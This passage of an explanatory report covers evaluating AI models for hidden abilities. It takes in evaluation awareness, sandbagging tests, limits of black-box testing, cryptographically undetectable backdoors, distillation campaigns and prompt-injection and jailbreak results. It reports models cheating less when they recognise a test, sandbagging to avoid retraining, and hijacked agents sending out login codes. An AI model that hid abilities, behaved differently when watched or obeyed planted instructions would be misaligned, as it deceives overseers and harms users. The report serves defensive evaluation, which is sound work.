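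To learn how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a tester has to change what the model believes and keep the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured honesty, so it doesn't show whether the same line would change a model's score on a test of ability.

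Developers may not publish such comparisons. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

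*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a similar experiment that tests for sandbagging. The researchers give a model harmless data-analysis questions but tell it that the questions measure its ability to falsify research. They also tell it that it has answered ten correctly, and that one more correct answer will send it for training that removes this ability and damages its other skills. Because the questions are harmless, the tester can first measure how well the model does without the threat. If its score drops when the threat is added, this shows that the model will sandbag when it believes the stakes are real, but not that it did so on any earlier test.

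## How many tests it takes to rule out a hidden ability

A model may show an ability only on certain inputs, and a tester who never tries one of those inputs will miss it. If the ability appears on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that $m$ random tests find it at least once is

$$P(\text{found}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

When $\varepsilon$ is one in 100,000, 10,000 tests have only about a 9.5% chance of finding the ability. Raising that chance to 95% takes about $3/\varepsilon$ tests, or 300,000.

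| Share of inputs that show the ability | Chance that 10,000 tests find it | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | About 3 billion |

The last row matters because engineers of safety-critical systems typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Three billion tests would take 95 years at one test a second. The reviewers conclude that black-box testing alone can't give that level of assurance.

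A clean result from too few tests should hardly change a defender's mind. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability that appears in about one in 100,000 tests. After 10,000 tests without a sign of it, the chance is still 47.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to pass all of them as a model with a rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.05% is only 1.3 times as likely to do so as one with a rate of 0.1%.

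### Rare in testing, common in use

An ability that appears once in 100,000 test inputs can be common once the model is in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models like this. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly in clear weather and then driven every day in a snowy region. Someone can also train such a condition into a model deliberately. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers trained models to turn harmful depending on the year given in the system prompt.

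In Srivastava's version, the model has a hidden switch that each input turns on or leaves off. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs turn it on, but at least a fraction $\delta$ of inputs in real use do. The average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, is $\ell_0$ with the switch off and $\ell_1$ with it on, and $L$ is the difference between the two. If $p$ is the share of real inputs that turn the switch on, the risk the tester wants to estimate is

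$$R = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0$$

Now compare this model with a safe one that has no switch but otherwise gives the same answers. Their risks differ by at least $\delta L$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ or more, none of the $m$ random tests turns the switch on, and the tester sees the same thing from both models. It must then give both the same estimate. An estimate that is close to one true value is far from the other, so the average error over the two models is at least half the gap. Srivastava's proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, which gives a bound half as large:

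$$\text{expected error on the worse of the two models} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the switch takes the model from harmless to fully harmful ($L = 1$), and it is turned on by half of real inputs but only one test input in 100,000. The true risks are 0% for the safe model and 50% for the other. After 10,000 tests, Srivastava's bound is $0.125 \times 0.905$, or about 11 percentage points, and the bound from the direct argument is 23. No statistical technique can reduce the error below 23 points, because the data contain no more information. After 300,000 tests, Srivastava's bound falls to 0.6 points, because the tester has probably seen the switch turn on.

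### Why follow-up questions don't help

A skilled tester would use each answer to choose the next input instead of drawing inputs at random. Srivastava defeats this strategy by scattering the inputs that turn the switch on. Suppose every possible input gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the switch turns on when that number is below $\varepsilon$. The numbers for any $m$ inputs are independent, so a tester who has tried 9,999 inputs without success has learned nothing about which to try next. However the tester chooses $m$ inputs, the probability that at least one turns the switch on is at most $m\varepsilon$.

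The resulting bound on the error is much weaker than the one for random tests:

$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers, it is about 0.0002 percentage points. The bound contains $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$ because a random scatter covers, on average, the same tiny share of real inputs as of test inputs. So the theorem shows that choosing questions cleverly may not find the switch any faster, but it doesn't show that missing the switch would matter. Missing it would matter if somebody knew the scattered inputs and could supply them at will.

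### Switches that no feasible search finds

Cryptography makes that possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to keep a backdoor, a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount.

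Their construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the key's owner wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

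A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. For example, if one random input in $2^{128}$ carries a valid signature, a tester needs about $10^{39}$ random tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help, because a method that worked would also break the signature scheme.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and doesn't have the secret key. Srivastava gives a related argument with a further condition, that the tester can't compute the function the model uses to check its inputs. A tester who could compute it would be able to make an input that passes. Signatures don't have this weakness, since knowing how to check one doesn't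 help anyone forge it.

A hidden ability that works only on signed inputs would be a stronger form of the password-locked models that researchers use to study sandbagging. A tester who can only ask questions already can't guess a long random password. But anyone who sees the password once can use it on every task, while seeing many signed inputs doesn't let a tester sign a new one. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version of this kind of backdoor for image classifiers, with extra computation as its main drawback.

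### What access to the weights adds

With the weights, a defender can use a probe to tell whether the switch is on. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of cases with the switch on that the probe gets right, $\alpha_0$ the same share with the switch off, and $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. A probe that guesses has $\gamma = 0$ and a perfect one has $\gamma = 1$. To estimate the risk to within $t$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing by more, Srivastava calculates that it is enough to have

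$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 t^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from real use and as many from testing. For a probe with $\alpha_0 = 0.95$ and $\alpha_1 = 0.85$, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

The probe may not solve the problem of rare conditions, even though the formula doesn't contain $\varepsilon$. The tester needs a sample of real inputs, and if it can score the model's answers to them, a plain average over about 740 gives the same accuracy without a probe. The proof also treats every test input as if it showed how the model behaves with the switch on. If only one input in 100,000 does, a set of 62,000 would contain fewer than one on average.

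A determined developer may also be able to hide the switch from someone who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for small networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. The developer draws those weights from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise to anyone who doesn't know a secret direction. Telling the two apart would require solving problems that cryptographers consider infeasible. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built one version with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from a clean model. They didn't reproduce the proof that no better test exists.

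Later work covers larger networks, with restrictions. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the idea to already-trained image classifiers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on the tester's computing power, but their networks must have a fixed random first layer, and their backdoor only makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can do better than the key's owner. For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) requires every model, clean or backdoored, to go through a scrambling step that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical.

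These results are about changing a model's outputs, which is very different from hiding a skill like hacking. The skill must be in the weights, so a defender may be able to bring it out with further training, without finding what triggers it. Greenblatt and colleagues often did this with a single training example. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer could block this by rebuilding a network so that ordinary training doesn't change it. But a defender would notice that training had no effect and would have good reason to be suspicious.

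A defender who runs the suspect model on its own machines can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can work when the attacker can't choose the trigger and the backdoor changes few enough answers relative to the model's complexity. But it also shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method exists for general programs. Checking inputs is also little use against a model the opponent runs, because the defender never sees them.

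### Worst cases and typical ones

All these bounds describe the worst model somebody could build. Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have such switches. The bounds also assume that the model shows no sign of the switch when it is off, but real models often show some.

One open model repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among its suspected triggers, but none of them set off the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which needs access to the model, found 36 of 41 planted backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula at the start of this section, zero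 false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French when it reads a short Latin phrase. The signal from this phrase travelled through the network in a form that a search for language-related activity would miss.

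Testers can also do much better than random inputs. If they can narrow the search to inputs on which the ability appears once in 100 times, they need 299 tests instead of 300,000. If the switch depends on the year, trying 20 different years is enough. Kaur quantifies the benefit of targeted tests. Suppose an expert's attempt would succeed 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on a safe one. One failed attempt then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the dangerous model failed on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the safe one on 0.05%, the same shift would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. But the 90% figure has to come from models known to be dangerous in the same way, and a defender looking for an unknown switch doesn't have any.

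When a behaviour's probability changes gradually from one question to the next, a tester can forecast how likely it is on untested questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability $p$ that each question produces a harmful answer, and found that the score $-\ln(-\ln p)$ of the riskiest question rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. If the riskiest of 100 questions has $p = 0.0001$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $p = 0.001$, the line predicts $p \approx 0.02$ for the riskiest of 100,000.

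Forecasts for 90,000 questions, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of the misuse cases. Most of these experiments used token probabilities, though the method also worked in a smaller trial with repeated answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers another approach that needs only prompts and answers. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that test questions resemble real ones. A signature-based switch would defeat their method, because nothing in $p$ would reveal the switch until an input carried a valid signature.

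### An opponent who expects to be examined

Whether the worst case is realistic depends on who built the model and why. A company that sells a model wants customers to find its abilities, so it has little reason to hide them behind a key. Accidental gaps like the car in snow are more likely in its model, and the remedy is to test on inputs from real use.

A state agency or criminal group that expects an examination fits the assumptions better. It can choose a condition that no tester would guess, keep it secret, and supply it whenever it uses the model. The assumption that the locked model gives no hints is harder to satisfy. The auditing game showed that a team can train a sandbagger whose answers look natural, but not that it can make every answer match a weaker model's.

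A much simpler option for the opponent is to attack with a different model from the one it lets the defender test. More tests of the first model wouldn't help then, and neither would access to its weights. For underperformance that testers can't detect from behaviour, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) recommends adding a source of evidence that the tested system doesn't control. Records of real attacks can provide such evidence, because an opponent has to use a hidden ability to benefit from it.

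## Training a copy from a model's answers

A defender with query access can test a target model but can't look inside it, and the provider sees every test and charges for it. To get around these limits, the defender can collect the target's answers and train a second model, or surrogate, on them. The defender can then inspect the surrogate and run it as often as it likes. Researchers call this technique distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

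The defender starts with a large set of prompts, records the target's answer to each, and picks a starting model, usually an open-weight one. It then adjusts the starting model's weights to make the recorded answers more probable. If $y_t$ is token $t$ of the target's answer to prompt $x$, and $q$ is the probability that the copy gives to that token, training lowers the total

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

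If the copy gives a token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the total, while at 90% it adds only 0.11. The defender holds some prompts back from training to check whether the copy has learned anything general or only memorised answers.

### Three kinds of likeness

A copy can give the same answers as the target, do equally well at its tasks, or make the same mistakes. Suppose a target answers 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and a defender has trained two copies that also score 900:

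| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 900 |
| Same answer as the target | 813 | 920 |
| Target's 100 mistakes repeated | 3 | 60 |

Copy A's mistakes are unrelated to the target's. Copy A and the target are both right on about 810 questions and both wrong on 10, and they pick the same wrong option by chance on about 3 of those 10. So two unrelated models can agree on 81% of questions just because both are usually right. Copy B repeats 60 of the target's mistakes and makes its other 40 mistakes on questions that the target answered correctly.

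A competitor who wants a product would be equally happy with either copy. A defender who wants to predict what the target will do needs the copy whose answers match the target's more often, and a defender looking for weak points needs the one that repeats the target's mistakes, though weaknesses found on a copy may not carry over to the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls success at the task "accuracy" and agreement with the original "fidelity".

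The choice of starting model may matter a lot for copying the target's subtler traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both models had the same base model. A defender who has identified the target's family should therefore start from a member of that family if one is available.

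### From solving equations to imitating style

Early researchers could copy simple models almost perfectly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that Amazon and a company called BigML ran for their customers. One common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability $p$, so that

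$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each query gives one linear equation, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to find the model's $d$ weights and one constant. Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and just over a minute.

Nobody can solve for all of a language model's weights this way. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models from their outputs, but the layers below it have to be imitated, and early attempts at this worked badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the copies closed little or none of the gap between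 the starting model and ChatGPT, except where the training data closely covered the test.

The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which misled the raters. Adding more data of the same kind helped little, but starting from a better model helped a lot.

### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave results, with little of the reasoning behind them. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, and training a copy on those steps transfers much more capability, at least in mathematics and programming.

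In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a copy of its own model, R1, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The copy scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, while R1 scored 79.8%. The same Qwen model scored 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning.

Far smaller training sets can also work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. The number of AIME problems it solved, out of 30, rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when they made it reason for longer. A thousand worked examples can't teach much mathematics to a model that doesn't know any, so the traces must mostly have taught it to use the mathematics it already knew.

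*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a model on traces that ended in wrong answers, and its accuracy was only 3.2% lower than after training on correct ones. Shuffling the order of the steps lowered accuracy much more. This makes it harder to judge a model by its copy, because a copy can apparently improve a lot by imitating wrong work.

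### The distillation campaigns

Reasoning traces are valuable enough that leading American companies now hide or summarise them. In 2026 these companies and the American government accused Chinese developers of collecting answers, and sometimes hidden reasoning, from American models on a massive scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) named seven companies and gave much higher numbers:

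| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named without a count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

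The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought recordings of other people's conversations with Claude.

If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the February total would be 16 billion tokens, about 100 times the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used. Alibaba's 151 billion tokens would be under 2% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run. The campaigns were therefore very large for fine-tuning but too small to build a whole model from.

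The counts also include exchanges that nobody trained on directly. Zhipu used Claude largely to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, according to Anthropic, and several companies had Claude grade other models' answers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that such figures are providers' allegations, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods.

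OpenAI's case was smaller and more narrowly aimed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to obtain "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of how it worked through a task. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By the time OpenAI shut the operation down on 28 July, it suspected 15,000 users of involvement.

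The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

### How the accusers identified the companies

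Anthropic gave the most detail. In February it said it had relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and the metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. This evidence is sensible, but Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

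OpenAI was more cautious. It wasn't sure that all the activity was connected, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It was also less open about its reasons. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

The agencies list which American models DeepSeek and Moonshot copied and for what skills, but don't say how they know, and some of the details look wrong. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later updates to V3 could explain why the newer models are on the list, but not the dates. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anthropic's evidence supports the main charge for five of the six companies,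 but these apparent errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied what and when.

### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The second point is true, and Anthropic says much the same. The dispute is over whether the companies had permission.

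A White House adviser claimed that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Moonshot didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment in July, but *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a reply from an employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Several AI experts also called the accusations "political" or "reckless".

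Xian's dates are questionable because Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) puts Fable's general release on 9 June. Even two weeks would be enough to add a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used some of them, or have used earlier Claude models for months.

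### How much the companies gained

None of this shows how much better the Chinese models became. The agencies argue from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. But the number of answers a company collects is a poor guide to how much they improved its model, as Gudibande and colleagues' experiment showed. The House Homeland Security Committee also concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

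Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but it gives no figures. It also has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work.

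A proper measurement would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the American answers and one without. Only the accused companies could make that exact comparison. Benchmark scores can't replace it because, as SCSP acknowledges, they don't separate domestic progress from gains due to distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and list it with smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and help from American models in research.

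"Plausibly significant" seems about right, since the experiments with reasoning traces make a real gain likely, but nobody outside the companies knows its size. The size matters to a defender forecasting a rival's progress, because losing access to American models would slow a developer only if it depended on fresh answers from them.

### What a copy reveals about the original

Suppose a defender's copy solves a hacking task, and the defender wants to know whether the target could do it too. Let $a$ be the chance that the copy succeeds if the target can do the task, and $b$ the chance that it succeeds if the target can't. A success multiplies the odds that the target can do the task by $a/b$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. With invented values for $a$ and $b$, a defender who starts at 50% would end up here:

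| Starting model | $a$ | $b$ | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Strong | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |

If the starting model is weak, a copy's success at a task is good evidence that the target can do it too, because the starting model probably couldn't have succeeded without training on the target's answers. The defender learns almost nothing from a failure, since the copy would usually fail even if the target could do the task. A copy made from a strong starting model succeeds more often, but its successes are weaker evidence about the target.

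The defender can estimate $b$ by training a second copy from the same starting model on the same prompts, but with answers from a model known to be unable to do the task. If the second copy does about as well as the first, the first copy's performance comes from the starting model or the practice. Dacheng Li and colleagues' result suggests this will often happen in mathematics.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows that a copy's ability can differ greatly from that of a model it learned from. According to Anthropic, before the release Z.ai had another American company's best model solve hacking puzzles and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic says it has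 seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Anyone who treated GLM-5.3 as a copy of Opus 4.6 would probably greatly overestimate Opus 4.6's hacking ability.

A copy can also fail because the target was withholding ability. A password-locked model imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password, so a copy trained on its answers without the password learns to imitate the weaker model too. Further training can often recover the hidden skill from the original, but not from the copy, because the copy's weights never contained it.

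The provider may tamper with the answers too. The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and a defender who sends tens of thousands of similar prompts will look like one. The copy could then have weaknesses that the provider introduced.

The answers may not come from the target. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the replies as Kimi's. It says DeepSeek did something similar for selected users of coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenCode. A defender using either service at the time might have copied or tested Claude instead of the target. If the target's weights are public, the defender can avoid this problem by running them directly, or can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare the service's answers with those the weights produce.

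Giving the target a task is therefore nearly always a better way to find out whether it can do the task than testing a copy. A copy is more useful when the defender needs to look inside a model, needs to run it many thousands of times, or has lost access to the target and has only recorded answers.

### Measuring agreement

The defender must test a copy on prompts held back from training before relying on it. The simplest measure is the share of these prompts on which the copy and the target give the same answer. Because a language model's output is partly random, the defender should also give the target each prompt twice. If the target's two answers match 90% of the time, a copy whose answers match the target's 85% of the time is close to the best possible result.

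Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that student models often differed considerably from the teacher models they were trained to copy, even when the students were large enough to match them exactly.

An average can also hide a complete failure on rare inputs. If a fraction $r$ of prompts are of some unusual type, overall agreement is

$$A = (1-r)\,A_{\text{common}} + r\,A_{\text{rare}}$$

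Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for help with an attack, and the copy agrees with the target on 99.1% of the others. Overall agreement is 99.1% if the copy always matches the target on attack prompts and 99.0% if it never does. With 10,000 held-out prompts, the standard error is also about 0.1 percentage points, so the defender couldn't tell from overall agreement whether the copy always or never matches the target on the prompts that matter most to the defender.

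The remedy is to test the rare type of prompt separately. If copy and target agree on all of 300 attack prompts, the defender can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 1% of such prompts. Tramèr and colleagues similarly measured their copies' errors both on ordinary data and on inputs spread evenly over the whole input range. But a defender can only sample the kinds of input it has thought of. If the target has a secret trigger that never appeared in the prompts used to train the copy, the copy won't have learned it, and the two will agree on every held-out prompt that lacks the trigger.

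### What a defender may copy

The main legal obstacle is usually the contract. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's contain a similar ban. A company that builds a surrogate for security tests and never sells it might argue that it isn't competing, but it still risks a lawsuit and the loss of its account. Getting written permission first would be safer, as Carlini and colleagues did before they recovered the last layers of OpenAI models.

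The experts quoted by Shen argued that copying K3's alleged teacher wouldn't be theft of intellectual property, because an AI model's output isn't copyrighted. This may well be right under American law, but any contract that forbids the copying would still apply. American trade secret law permits reverse engineering but forbids obtaining secrets by misrepresentation, so a defender who signs up under a false name weakens its legal position.

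Some developers allow copying. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, though the House committees report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A defender facing an open model can usually study the weights directly, so has less need of a copy.

A defender also has to keep its copy secure. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. A copy built to study a dangerous model may therefore be dangerous too, and easier to steal than the original if it is kept on an ordinary research server.

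## Finding weak points and predicting whether they transfer

A defender can look for a target model's weak points by attacking it in a controlled test and recording how often the target fails, or by finding a weakness in a surrogate, such as a copy trained on the target's answers, and predicting that the target shares it. Researchers say that an attack or failure transfers when it can be reproduced on another model. Direct tests are more reliable, but the target's owner may notice them. A defender who uses a surrogate has to judge how likely each weakness is to transfer.

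### Attacking the target directly

CAISI tested for weak points directly in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and sent users' login details to the attacker. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

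A ratio such as "12 times" doesn't tell a defender how often an agent fails, which could be 1% of the time or half of it. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives some of the underlying rates:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Model gives detailed harmful answers to public jailbreaks | 95–100% | 5–12% |

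CAISI's political superiors clearly welcomed the result, and the Commerce Secretary said in the announcement that "American AI dominates". But the gaps are too wide to be explained by a slightly unfair choice of attacks, and outsiders have found similar weaknesses in a newer DeepSeek model. *Security Stress Test*, from FAR.AI, reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% against the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own API.

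The hijacking results don't hold for every Chinese model. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and other models, delivering them through emails, calendar events and documents. It used practice cases to choose the most effective attack for each model, then measured the success rate on new cases. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer can train a model to resist published attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would respond to new ones. For this reason, NIST had already recommended adapting hijacking tests to each system, and CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

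### Thousands of attempts by people

People can often find attacks that an automated search misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

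Even the lowest rate offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5 would be about 10% after 20 attempts and 63% after 200. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would be 83% after 20 attempts. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That bound doesn't cover attackers with several turns, who could adapt to the agent's replies. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a different group of attackers could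 have produced different rates.

Capability correlated only weakly with resistance to hijacking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the most vulnerable. A defender therefore can't infer a model's resistance to hijacking from its general ability score.

### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, is an extreme example of a capable system with a severe weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat it. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see its outputs, but their method didn't use its weights. They also trained the opponent against earlier, weaker versions, which KataGo's developer publishes. A defender who sees only a program's moves would have much less information.

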